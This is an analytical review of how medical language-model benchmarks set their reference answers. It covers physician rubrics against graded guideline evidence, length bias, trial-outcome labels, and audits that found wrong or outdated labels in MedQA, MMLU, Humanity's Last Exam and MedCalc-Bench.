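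Physicians can predict that a model might fail to send someone with chest pain to hospital and write a criterion for it, but they can't list every wrong number a reply might contain. A general criterion such as "contains no false statements" makes the grader rely on its own knowledge, and criteria shared across questions did worse than specific ones in this experiment.

Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in a reply against search results. In pairs with tied rubric scores, this found most of the inserted errors. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of o3's original replies, and nobody checked whether those claims were false. Some may have been real mistakes, so the false-alarm rate could be anywhere up to 55%.

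HealthBench and similar tests have a serious limitation when used to judge treatment claims. A reply that recommends the right drug at a hundred times the right dose can get full marks if the rubric mentions only the drug.

### Longer answers score higher

A model can raise its score by writing more if extra sentences can earn points and new mistakes often go unpenalized. Zhao and colleagues tested this by asking DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise, ordinary and detailed interpretations of 406 scenarios and laboratory reports. DeepSeek's median answer length grew from about 500 Chinese characters to 1,900, and Qwen's from about 800 to 2,500. Both models' scores rose with length, by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters.

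They used this figure to adjust the scores of all ten systems, subtracting points for answers longer than the median and adding points for shorter ones. The ranking on the laboratory reports didn't change. On the written scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which wrote the longest answers, fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3.

Adjusting scores for length in this way can show whether a ranking depends on length, but the adjusted score isn't necessarily more accurate. Asking a model for detail changes what it says as well as how much, and some of the points this adds to its score were probably for correct and useful information. Subtracting those points penalises thorough answers as well as padded ones. Zhao and colleagues also estimated the effect from two models and applied it to ten, and they treat the result only as a check.

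### Doctors taking the test

Another way to test a rubric is to have physicians who didn't write it answer the questions. On HealthBench, physicians working without AI scored 0.13. Physicians who could use OpenAI's models from April 2025 scored 0.48, about the same as the models alone (0.49).

Zheng and colleagues found a similar result when they asked physicians to answer 285 of their Chinese cases and had other physicians grade the answers against each case's 30 criteria. The average answer met 10.2 criteria, or 34%, while the 11 models met between 40% and 52% across the full benchmark. Different graders scored the physicians and the models, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

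Physicians probably know more than a third of what matters about such cases, but a rubric lists everything its writers would like to see, and a busy doctor writes only a few lines. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, supports this explanation. Physicians who had plenty of time and could look things up wrote answers that scored higher than both the doctors' original online replies and the best model's answers.

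Zheng and colleagues responded by giving no credit for the first nine criteria that an answer meets. An answer that meets 10 gets 1 point out of 21, and one that meets 15 gets 6. On this scale, the models scored between 18% and 33%. The threshold is at least based on what physicians did, though most of the physicians who wrote and graded the answers were still in training. But every criterion has equal weight, so an answer that omits a vital warning can score as well as one that omits only a courtesy.

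Zhao and colleagues didn't have physicians answer the questions in Med Evidence Bench, so nobody knows whether a specialist interpreting the same laboratory reports would score above or below the best system's 0.447.

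## Whether expert opinion or graded evidence should set the right answer

The physicians who wrote HealthBench's criteria relied on their own judgement and did not have to cite published evidence. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues object to this in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (2025). Their argument has roughly the following premises.

Premise 1: Expert opinion is weaker evidence than systematic reviews and randomised trials.

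Premise 2: HealthBench's rubrics rest on expert opinion.

Premise 3: Experts' opinions partly reflect regional habits and personal quirks.

Premise 4: A model earns points for matching the rubric, whatever the reason behind each criterion.

Conclusion: HealthBench can reward regional habits and personal quirks as if they were medical facts.

Mutisya and colleagues think the problem is worst for low- and middle-income countries, because HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases and its criteria may not match local guidelines. They also worry that a model trained by rewarding answers that score well on a rubric could pick up one physician's habits.

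They propose tying each criterion to a particular version of a clinical guideline that draws on systematic reviews and GRADE ratings. Criteria with better evidence would carry more weight, and overrides would change the expected answer where local conditions require it. They also want to add patients' outcomes as these become known. These were all proposals, but Zhao and colleagues have since built the first part, the links to versioned sources, into Med Evidence Bench.

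### How far the premises hold

Premise 1 has good historical support when the question is whether a treatment works. Howick, Koletsi and colleagues (2022) recall in *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective according to high quality evidence* that doctors widely prescribed antiarrhythmic drugs to prevent deaths from heart attacks, until a placebo-controlled trial found that the drugs increased deaths. Experts also advised parents to put babies to sleep on their stomachs to keep them from choking on vomit. Large observational studies later linked this position to sudden infant death. Before these findings, a panel of physicians might well have agreed on both points, and a benchmark based on their judgment would have recorded the wrong answers despite high inter-rater agreement, as measured by kappa.

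Premise 2 is true in that the criteria have no sources attached. But a physician who writes that a reply should recommend a certain drug may be remembering a guideline or a trial, so the opinion is often secondhand evidence. Also, only a third of HealthBench's criteria concern accuracy. Warner and colleagues list emergency referrals, responding under uncertainty and giving the right amount of detail among HealthBench's themes, and it isn't obvious what evidence a systematic review could provide on most of these.

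The Japanese adaptation of HealthBench supports premise 3, since its translated rubric penalised replies for giving the right ambulance number for Japan. Zheng and colleagues add that HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China. However, HealthBench's physicians come from 60 countries and 26 specialties, a wider range than most guideline panels have. Quirks are most likely in criteria that one physician wrote for one conversation, and least likely in the 34 criteria that several physicians validated.

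Premise 4 describes how rubrics work, so the conclusion follows, but it states only what can happen. To estimate how often it happens, researchers could compare each criterion in a random sample of HealthBench's accuracy criteria with current guidelines from several countries and count the conflicts.

### What guidelines rest on

The remedy assumes that guidelines provide something better than expert opinion. Cardiology is a good test of this because it has many large trials and its societies label the evidence behind each recommendation. Level A means several randomised trials or a single large one, level B means one randomised trial or observational studies, and level C means expert opinion only. *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019) counted the levels in the then current American and European guidelines.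 *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) extended the count to 2024.

| Level of evidence | American, to 2018 (2,930 recommendations) | European, to 2018 (3,399) | Both, 2013–2024 (10,923) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5% | 14.2% | 14.1% |
| B | 50.0% | 31.0% | 40.0% |
| C | 41.5% | 54.8% | 46.0% |

Nearly half of the recommendations therefore rest on the kind of evidence that Mutisya and colleagues object to in HealthBench. Even among firm recommendations, which tell doctors that they should or should not do something, 38% of the American ones and 50% of the European ones had only expert opinion behind them. The evidence did not improve with new editions either. In the 16 American guidelines that Fanaroff and colleagues could compare with an earlier edition, the median share of recommendations at level A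 was 9.0% in the newer edition and 11.7% in the earlier one.

The levels also depend on who assigns them. On 17 topics covered by both European and American guidelines, the European society put 13.3% of its recommendations at level A, and the American societies put 7.5% there. But Gomes and colleagues found that only 2 of the 47 European guidelines reported a systematic search for evidence, compared with 27 of the 29 American ones. A benchmark that weighted criteria by each society's own labels would tend to give more points for following the less rigorous guidelines.

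Mutisya and colleagues ask for GRADE ratings, which would put all the evidence on one scale, but many guidelines don't use GRADE. *A Comparison of Different Guidelines for the Treatment of Acute Heart Failure* compared five prominent guidelines and found that differences in how they grade evidence made their recommendations hard to compare directly. Benchmark developers would need experts to regrade much of the evidence.

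GRADE ratings are often low. Howick and colleagues randomly sampled Cochrane reviews published between 2008 and 2021, and found 1,567 treatments that reviewers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care and rated with GRADE. Only 158 (10.1%) had high-quality evidence for the first primary outcome listed. For 87 (5.6%), that evidence also showed a significant benefit and the reviewers considered the treatment effective. For 58% of the treatments, the best evidence for any outcome was of low or very low quality. Harms were measured for only 37%.

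Many of the 94% of treatments have moderate-certainty evidence of a benefit, and others have had no good trial, so the study's title doesn't mean that they all fail. *Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials*, an older count of 852 Cochrane reviews, also suggests that reviewers often can't decide. In 58% of the reviews, they concluded that the evidence was insufficient to support or refute an intervention, though in nearly half they judged at least one intervention effective.

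These figures point to a problem with giving more points to criteria with better evidence. For many treatments, the right answer is that the effect is uncertain. For example, the claim that rapamycin gives people more healthy years has very low certainty, and a benchmark of treatment claims should catch a model that presents this benefit as established. If points rise with certainty, the model loses fewer points for that mistake than for almost any other.

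It seems better to base the right answer on the certainty of the evidence, and the points it is worth on the harm an error could do. Zhao and colleagues do roughly this. Their weights reflect clinical importance and potential harm, and they record the certainty of the evidence separately.

### The case for physicians' rubrics

Defenders of HealthBench can argue that trials don't address most of what a good reply contains, without claiming that physicians' opinions are as good as trials. For example, nobody will randomly assign people with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance or stay at home. The American Heart Association's *Applying Class of Recommendation and Level of Evidence* (2019) similarly states that a guideline recommendation at level C isn't necessarily weak, because many important questions don't lend themselves to trials and there may still be a very clear consensus that a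 treatment is useful.

Guidelines also lack direct recommendations for many patients. *GAPS* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a woman in the second trimester of pregnancy with a small, hazy spot on her lung. The lung cancer guideline contains no direct recommendation for her, but her doctor still has to decide what to do.

*GAPS* is an attempt to do without physicians' rubrics, which Chen, Sun and colleagues consider subjective and hard to produce in large numbers. They started from one American guideline on lung cancer, added the papers it cites and two further layers of citations, and had an AI agent write 1,691 criteria for 92 questions from this material. The agent put each question into PICO form, searched for evidence, noted conflicts and recorded how certain the evidence was. They left out cases that lacked adequate support in the collection.

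That exclusion makes the labels easier to defend, but it also removes many of the cases in which a doctor would most want help. GPT-5 averaged 0.45 on the seven difficult questions that remained with partial support, compared with 0.68 on cases that the evidence fully covered. With only seven difficult questions, the size of the drop is uncertain. The agent also looked for guidelines first and systematic reviews second, an order that Chen, Sun and colleagues call the GRADE hierarchy. But GRADE doesn't rank guidelines above the studies they cite. An agent that stops at the guideline may pick up a level C recommendation and present it as the best available evidence.

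Somebody has to judge whether even excellent evidence applies to the patient. The physicians who checked the grading in Med Evidence Bench agreed with each other less at this stage than at any other. Linking criteria to sources therefore doesn't remove the judgement, but it does let other people check it.

### When guidelines disagree

Guidelines from different countries can differ even when they draw on the same studies. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) compares American and German-language guidelines on osteoporosis, which both aim to find people whose fracture risk is high enough to need treatment. The American guideline combines bone density with a calculator that uses about ten variables, while the German-language one uses a tool with more than 50. The paper concludes that medical questions rarely have a single correct answer.

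What a treatment does doesn't depend on which country wrote the guideline. For example, a drug's effect on fractures in women with a given level of risk is the same under a European guideline as under an American one. But countries can reasonably disagree about how much risk justifies treatment, which drugs the health system should pay for and which test comes first. Most of the difficulty in setting the right answer arises when a benchmark mixes recommendations on these questions with claims about effects.

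The choice of guideline can also affect which model scores highest. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested whether models could correctly name the guideline behind their advice. GPT-5 did better than DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models on guidelines from most countries and institutions, but not on those from mainland China, where DeepSeek and Qwen were developed. A benchmark using only Chinese guidelines would therefore have ranked the models differently from one using American guidelines. No model named the right guideline more than 60% of the time for any country or institution.

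Developers have handled regional differences in guidance in several ways. For *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (2025), Mutisya and colleagues based their questions on Kenya's national guidelines, and Kenyan physicians helped refine the questions. This suits a clinic in Kenya, but the scores are weak evidence of how a model would perform elsewhere. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) tests these differences by comparing regional editions of the same guidance. A model that learned mostly from American texts may apply American thresholds everywhere, and a benchmark based on a single edition can't reveal this.

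Zhao and colleagues compared the populations, conditions and recommendations in the conflicting guidelines, and independent experts resolved any cases that remained unclear. The benchmark therefore still relies on expert opinion for its hardest labels, even though it was built to trace every medical claim to published evidence.

### One reply, three scores

Suppose a 70-year-old woman with fairly low bone density asks whether to take alendronate, a tablet that slows bone loss, and two guidelines disagree. A global guideline puts her fracture risk above its threshold and recommends starting now. Her own country's guideline uses a different calculator, puts her below the threshold and recommends waiting. Both recommend another scan in two years. A panel of physicians would first ask whether she has kidney problems or trouble swallowing, since either could make the tablet unsuitable.

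A model replies that alendronate lowers the risk of fractures, that she should start taking it now and that she should have another scan in two years. The table shows the reply's score under three schemes. In the two that use guidelines, a criterion is worth 4 points if the evidence behind it has high certainty, 3 if moderate, 2 if low and 1 if very low.

| Criterion | Physicians' rubric | Global guideline | Global guideline with local override |
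|---|---|---|---|
| States that the drug lowers fracture risk | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Asks about kidneys and swallowing first | 0 of 6 | Not scored | Not scored |
| Recommends starting now | Not scored | 3 of 3 | Replaced |
| Recommends waiting | Not scored | Not scored | 0 of 2 |
| Recommends a scan in two years | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | 40% | 100% | 71% |

The third score is the strangest because the reply loses only 2 of 7 points even though it contradicts the local guideline on the woman's only question. The loss is small because the evidence for waiting is weak. The reply loses points for ignoring a possible danger only under the physicians' rubric. A careful developer would add the guideline's contraindications, which would bring the scores closer together.

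The local override also works only if the question says where the woman lives. Otherwise, it would be unfair to penalize a model for choosing the wrong guideline. The developer could name the country in the question, or give credit to answers that point out that thresholds differ.

The first criterion is consistent with all three schemes. In a benchmark of treatment claims, graded evidence should set the label for criteria of that kind. Expert opinion should only fill gaps in the evidence, and the benchmark should note where it does. Physicians should decide which questions a reply needs to include and when a situation is an emergency. A recommendation to start treatment or wait can be marked right or wrong only against a named guideline or what the patient says she wants.

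### Waiting for the trial

A developer could also avoid choosing between experts and guidelines by asking models about trials that haven't reported yet, then using the results as the labels. Fuellen and colleagues believe that the value of AI advice on longevity treatments can ultimately be proven only in this way, by running human studies of the treatments that the AI rates highly.

*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from randomised drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers have to register what they will measure before a trial starts, so a program can write the questions without knowing the results. Most questions ask whether the treatment group will do significantly better than the comparison group on a particular outcome. Others ask whether the trial will meet an endpoint, or whether the treatment will turn out better, worse or no different.

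The platform is meant to run four rounds a year. Entrants submit predictions before a three-month window opens, and only trials whose first public results appear during that window count. A language model then works out the answers from the published results. A physician-scientist checked 100 of these answers and found that the results supported 99. Wang and colleagues also released two sets of past questions, one with 605 questions from trials that had no public results before the end of January 2025 and one with 857 from trials that had none before the end of August 2025.

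The table shows results for the August set. Balanced accuracy is the average of a system's accuracy on each group of questions that share a correct answer, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50% in the first two columns and 33% in the third. The last two rows show conventional statistical models trained on older trials, using features such as phase and number of patients.

| System | Significantly better? | Endpoint met? | Better, worse or no different? |
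|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 58.2% | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7% | 57.9% | 49.6% |
| Neural network | 67.6% | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| Random forest | 61.6% | 66.5% | 45.7% |

The language models were clearly better than chance on the first type of question, which makes up 77% of the set. Their results on endpoints are harder to interpret. GPT-5 scored 77.6% on endpoints in the January set, ahead of both statistical models, but fell well behind them in the August set. The third column covers only about 50 questions, and the 857 questions come from 240 trials, so differences of several points may be due to chance. The language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

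In the early experiments, giving the models animal and observational studies, which rank below trials in the evidence hierarchy, consistently made their predictions worse. Results from similar completed trials sometimes helped.

A big advantage of labels based on patients' results is that physicians' habits and guideline panels' preferences can't influence them. The models also can't have learned these results in training, a possibility that *DeepImagine* (2026) describes as a weakness of older collections of trial predictions.

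But a trial result is a noisy label for whether a drug works. Suppose that half of the drugs under test work, that a trial of a working drug has an 80% chance of showing a significant benefit, and that a trial of a useless drug has a 2.5% chance. Someone who knew which drugs work would still predict only 89% of the results correctly. Many of the answers scored as wrong would be about effective drugs whose trials missed the effect.

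Predicting a trial's result is also different from weighing the evidence. Before a trial, the correct answer may be that nobody knows, and the result doesn't make that answer wrong. Benchmark developers could ask models for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If a model gives each of 100 trials a 70% chance of success, about 70 of them should succeed.

The biggest limitation is that only some claims are ever tested in a trial. *CT Open* covers registered drug trials, so it includes little on diets, most supplements or surgery, and a drug usually reaches a trial because a funder thought it was promising. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) gets labels sooner by checking which drug targets become the subject of new trials, but this measures what researchers decide to test, which is an even less direct measure of whether the treatment works. A claim about taking rapamycin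 for 20 years would get its label long after people had stopped using the model.

As a compromise, Fuellen and colleagues suggest using new meta-analyses that aren't yet in any model's training data. These appear less often than trial results and depend on the reviewers' judgement, but they combine all the relevant trials and usually cover more than drugs. If the reviewers also rate the certainty of the evidence, a model can get credit for answering that the effect is still unknown.

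## Wrong and outdated labels

Some labels will be wrong, however carefully developers choose between expert opinion and graded evidence. Some are wrong from the start, and others become wrong when new evidence arrives. A model can then lose points for a correct answer or gain points for a wrong answer that matches the label.

### Kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key. For *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), medical students screened questions from older benchmarks and found one that asks which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The ninth nerve was marked as correct, even though the options included the fifth nerve, which controls the main chewing muscles.

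Other items lack information needed to answer them. A physician who reviewed samples for Warner and colleagues found a MedQA question about an ECG, but the dataset doesn't include the ECG. Another item asks for the correct blade angle for scaling teeth, and its four options are just the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D".

An item can also have more than one defensible answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The label was oganesson, an element of which physicists have only ever made a few atoms. A chemist could reasonably have answered radon, since oganesson probably isn't even a gas. (Treatment questions on which competent experts differ are a harder version of this problem.)

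Sometimes the source doesn't support the label. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes, and its developers had GPT-4 extract the values needed. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes an item in which GPT-4 apparently mistook haemoglobin for albumin, so the label depends on an albumin level that no living patient could have.

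A label can also be right at first and wrong later. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep peanuts away from high-risk children until age three, and a question written then would probably have had "avoid" as its label. In 2015, a randomised trial found that high-risk babies who regularly ate peanut were much less likely to be allergic to it at age five.

Finally, a label may rest on a study that a journal has retracted. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published an analysis of about 96,000 hospital patients that linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths from COVID-19. It retracted the paper two weeks later because nobody could verify the data. If a benchmark had labelled the claim "supported" because of that paper, the retraction would have removed the label's basis without making the claim false. When Axfors and colleagues pooled the randomised trials in 2021, they found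 slightly more deaths with the drug. A retraction is therefore a reason to recheck the remaining evidence, not to reverse the label. This applies only to evidence labels, because a label that records merely that the abstract supports the claim is still correct, although there is little value in testing it.

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose that a share *e* of the labels are wrong, that a model is right on a share *a* of the sound items, and that it matches a wrong label with probability *m*. Its score will be:

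score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *em*

Wrong labels can make a less accurate model score higher than a more accurate one. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 95% that matches 3% of the wrong labels scores 85.8%. A model with a true accuracy of 93% that has learned the errors and matches 60% of the wrong labels scores 89.7%, almost four points higher.

More generally, the worse model scores higher whenever the better model's true lead is smaller than *e*/(1 − *e*) times the difference between their values of *m*. In this example, that threshold is 6.3 points.

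A model trained on wrong labels can learn their errors. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to calculate medical scores. They rewarded one copy for matching MedCalc-Bench's original labels and the other for matching labels they had recomputed. On 50 test items that physicians had worked out themselves, the first copy averaged 38.4% late in training and the second averaged 51.9%. The copies differed by only about one point on other medical tests, so the first seems mostly to have learned the benchmark's mistakes.

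Wrong labels also matter more as models improve. The table is for a hypothetical benchmark in which 5% of the labels are wrong and models match 3% of those wrong labels.

| True accuracy | Score | Apparent errors per 1,000 items | Share of these due to wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.2% | 429 | 11% |
| 80% | 76.2% | 239 | 20% |
| 95% | 90.4% | 96 | 51% |
| 99% | 94.2% | 58 | 84% |

A developer who reviews the 60% model's apparent mistakes will find that most are real, while most of the 99% model's will be errors in the benchmark's labels. Wrong labels also make the improvement from 95% to 99% look smaller than it is. Real errors fall by four fifths, but apparent errors fall by only two fifths. A model that always gave the true answer would score about 95%, and one that scored much higher would have to be matching wrong labels.

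### MedQA

For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), a team at Google had at least three US primary care physicians review each of the 1,273 questions in MedQA's English test set. Each physician answered the question, judged the recorded answer and noted any missing information. The team repeatedly drew groups of three from these physicians and counted a fault only when all three agreed. By this standard, 3.8% of the questions lacked information, 2.9% probably had a wrong label and 0.7% were ambiguous.

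These rates are low, but they can change the ranking at the top of a leaderboard. If 2.9% of labels are wrong, a model that matches 60% of the wrong labels could outscore one that matches 3% of them, even if the second model's true accuracy is up to 1.7 percentage points higher.

The rates also depend heavily on how many physicians have to agree. When a majority was enough, the team discarded up to 20.9% of the questions. Two generalists may have misjudged some of the extra discarded questions, since MedQA covers many specialties.

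Removing the faulty questions raised the score of the team's model, Med-Gemini, only from 91.1% to 91.8%, which implies that it had matched the recorded answer on roughly 80% of the removed questions. Many of these questions may be answerable without the missing figure, or the physicians may sometimes have been wrong about the labels. The model may also have learned some of the recorded answers, since its training included other MedQA questions. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

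### MMLU's medical subjects

MMLU is a general-knowledge benchmark with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 random questions from each subject. For each question, an annotator checked whether the question and options were clear, whether exactly one option was right, and whether the label matched it. Where possible, the annotator also traced the question to its original source. The researchers estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty, but the rate varies widely between subjects.

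| Subject | Faulty questions per 100 | Wrong label | Unclear question or options | No right answer, or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 57 | 33 | 16 | 8 |
| Human sexuality | 17 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Human aging | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| College medicine | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Nutrition | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Anatomy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clinical knowledge | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Professional medicine | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
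| Medical genetics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many of the wrong virology labels are for easy questions, such as what a pandemic is. Gema and colleagues suspect that something went wrong when MMLU's developers copied questions from a textbook. An average error rate for a whole benchmark can hide a problem like this.

The low error rates for clinical subjects may be too low. The 14 annotators were the paper's authors, who relied on search engines, textbooks and official websites. A wrong label on a difficult clinical question is much harder to spot this way than a wrong definition of a pandemic.

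The ten models that Gema and colleagues compared scored between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones. These scores imply that the models matched about a third of the faulty labels. One version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first. Gema and colleagues consider such changes in rank a critical problem, but only 43 virology questions were sound, and the four models in first place got just three more of them right than the model in last place (40 versus 37).

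Another of their results can't be due to faulty questions. GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43% after they removed 17 of the 100 questions. Even if GPT-4 had matched the label on all 17, it would still have scored nearly 90% on the rest. Something else must have changed, possibly how the scoring program read the answers.

### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam and wanted questions that the best models couldn't answer. People submitted questions through a website that tried each one on several models. A question with a short written answer went forward only if every model failed. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), people made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached the human reviewers. The organisers did not expect these reviewers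 to verify each solution in full.

Removing the questions that models answer correctly raises the share of wrong labels, because almost any model will be marked wrong on a question with a wrong label. Suppose that 5% of the submitted questions have wrong labels, and that the models' answers match 80% of the correct labels but only 2% of the wrong ones. About 20% of the remaining questions will then have wrong labels.

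In July 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI systems for scientific research, checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, it used human reviewers and AI analysis and found that the published literature contradicted about 29% of the answers or showed them to be misleading. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

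The organisers replied with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a biology, chemistry and health subset. The figure was 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The organisers consider this close to FutureHouse's method and result. Across all subjects, they estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4%, after two audits of 200 questions each with corrections in between. They also offered rewards for reporting errors and announced a version they will keep updating.

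Their defence of the disputed questions is partly convincing. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and the others didn't, so a single dissent doesn't prove a mistake. But they also argue that some answers come from contributors' own laboratory experience and are hard to verify in the literature. Such answers may be acceptable in a test of obscure knowledge, but a benchmark of treatment claims shouldn't use answers that outsiders can't check as labels.

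Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, answer and written solution, several models each attempted the question eight times, and a second group of experts decided whether it passed. Only 668 of the 2,500 questions passed unchanged. Two teams independently proposed repairs for the rest where they could. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 uncertain.

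Many of the revised questions had a fault only in the written solution, which doesn't affect scores, so we can't conclude that nearly three quarters of the exam's answers are false. Among the biology and medicine questions that failed the first check, 38% had a wrong answer. One of these questions was about a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The label placed the damage in the reticular formation, a diffuse network of cells in the brainstem, but the nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain.

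The corrections raised models' scores on the full exam by about 8 to 12 points. On the questions with a revised wording or answer, GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52%. The seven models with published scores ranked in the same order before and after, except for two that had been tied. All seven had matched only 8% to 20% of the original labels on the revised questions, so the faults lowered every model's score by a similar amount.

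Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes two of the models they tested. There is no sign that this skewed the results, since the Qwen model with published scores gained no more from the revised labels than its rivals did. A bigger concern is that models helped find the faults and suggest corrections. If experts tended to accept a plausible answer from a model, the revised labels would favour models in general.

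### MedCalc-Bench

Ye and colleagues used models even more heavily, because physicians' time was their scarcest resource. Five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked each of MedCalc-Bench's 1,047 test labels, along with the developers' notes on how they obtained it. At least four copies flagged the label as faulty in 26.6% of cases. Five copies then calculated each score from the patient's notes without seeing the label, and reached a consistent answer for 887 items. For 286 items, or 27.3% of the test set, that answer was either more than 5% away from the label or that the score couldn't be calculated.

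Three physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed items themselves, with one physician per item. Their answers matched the recomputed label on 37 items and the original label on 10.

Ye and colleagues conclude that at least 27% of the labels are likely to be wrong or impossible to calculate. "At least" seems too strong, because the physicians agreed with the original label in a fifth of the cases they saw. If that held for all 286 disputed items, the rate would be about 22%. But the 50 items were the ones with the largest disagreements, so they are a poor guide to the rest, and the 160 items on which Gemini gave inconsistent answers may include many more faults. The exact rate is uncertain, but it is several times higher than MedQA's, probably because a language model from 2023 or 2024 did much of the labelling.

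The wrong labels made good models look mediocre. Four leading models tested in February 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the new ones. Part of this gain may come from errors that the models share with Gemini.

### Checking only what models get wrong

An auditor with little time will usually start with the items that models fail. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked exam answers only where at most one of its models had matched the key. This check found two wrong keys in one school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions, but it would have missed any wrong key that most of the models' answers matched.

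An audit like this can turn a score that is too low into one that is too high. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and 100 of them have wrong labels. A model gets 810 of the 900 correctly labeled items right. On the other 100, it gives the true answer 60 times, repeats the wrong label 30 times and gives a different wrong answer 10 times. Its true accuracy is 87%, but it scores 84%.

Auditors who check only the model's 160 apparent errors will find 70 wrong labels. Correcting them raises the score to 90%, which is too high because the model still gets credit for repeating 30 other wrong labels. The problem is worse if the auditors work for the model's developer, because they will have corrected the labels that lowered their own model's score and left many that lower its competitors' scores.

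Developers can avoid this problem by drawing a random sample that includes items the models got right, and by hiding the models' answers from the experts. The random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If experts find 10 faults in 200 random items, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 9%. Developers can still search the models' failures for more faults to fix, but they shouldn't use those items to estimate the rate.

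### How quickly labels go out of date

None of these audits shows how often labels become outdated. Gema and colleagues sort faults into five types and Zhai and colleagues into 19, but neither scheme has a category for a retracted source or for a treatment that a later trial overturned. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from research on medicine rather than on benchmarks.

In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?* (2007), Shojania, Sampson and colleagues followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. They looked for signals that a review needed updating, such as new trials that changed the result's statistical significance, changed the effect size by at least half, or revealed an important harm. Half of the reviews had such a signal within 5.5 years of publication, 23% had one within two years, and 7% already had one on the day they were published.

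HealthFC's labels date from the end of 2022. At the pace that Shojania and colleagues found, about 40% of the reviews published then would have a signal for updating by the end of 2026. But far fewer of HealthFC's verdicts will have changed, because a treatment can be half as effective as reviewers thought and still work, and because many of the claims concern remedies that hardly anyone studies. MedEvidence's labels are less likely to go out of date, because each question is about what a particular set of studies shows, and the model is given those studies.

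Complete reversals are less common but not rare. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) reviewed more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading medical journals and identified 396 (13%) in which an established practice was no better than what it had replaced, or than doing less. Many of the trials tested new treatments, so 13% is not the share of medical practices that are wrong. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found 363 articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that tested an established practice, of which 146 (40%) contradicted it. Researchers are more likely to test practices they doubt, so the rate for medicine as a whole is presumably lower.

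Models tend to give the old answer after the medical consensus changes. In *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes built 16,501 questions from systematic reviews, including 512 on which the consensus had changed. All eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge to some extent.

This makes an outdated label more damaging than a random typing error. Hardly any model will match a typing error, so it lowers all their scores by about the same amount. But a model that learned mostly from older texts will match an outdated label, while one that looks up the latest trials will not. In the formula, *m* is high for the first model and low for the second, so the benchmark rewards the model whose advice is worse for patients.

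### Repairing and maintaining labels

Developers have four main ways to deal with faulty labels, and each misses something.

| Remedy | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Re-audit by experts | Wrong keys, missing information, ambiguity | Evidence that appears after the audit |
| Expiry dates | Any label that nobody has reviewed recently | Labels overturned before they expire |
| Versioned sources | Labels whose guideline or review has a new edition | New trials that no edition covers yet |
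| Retraction checks | Labels based on retracted studies | Bad studies that nobody has retracted |

Retraction checks are by far the easiest to run. The Retraction Watch database is free to use, and a short program could compare it with a benchmark's sources every night. If a label cites a systematic review, the program should also check the studies inside the review. But none of this is possible if the labels have no recorded sources, as in HealthBench. Tracking source versions also requires recorded sources, which is a good reason to link each label to its source, as Med Evidence Bench does.

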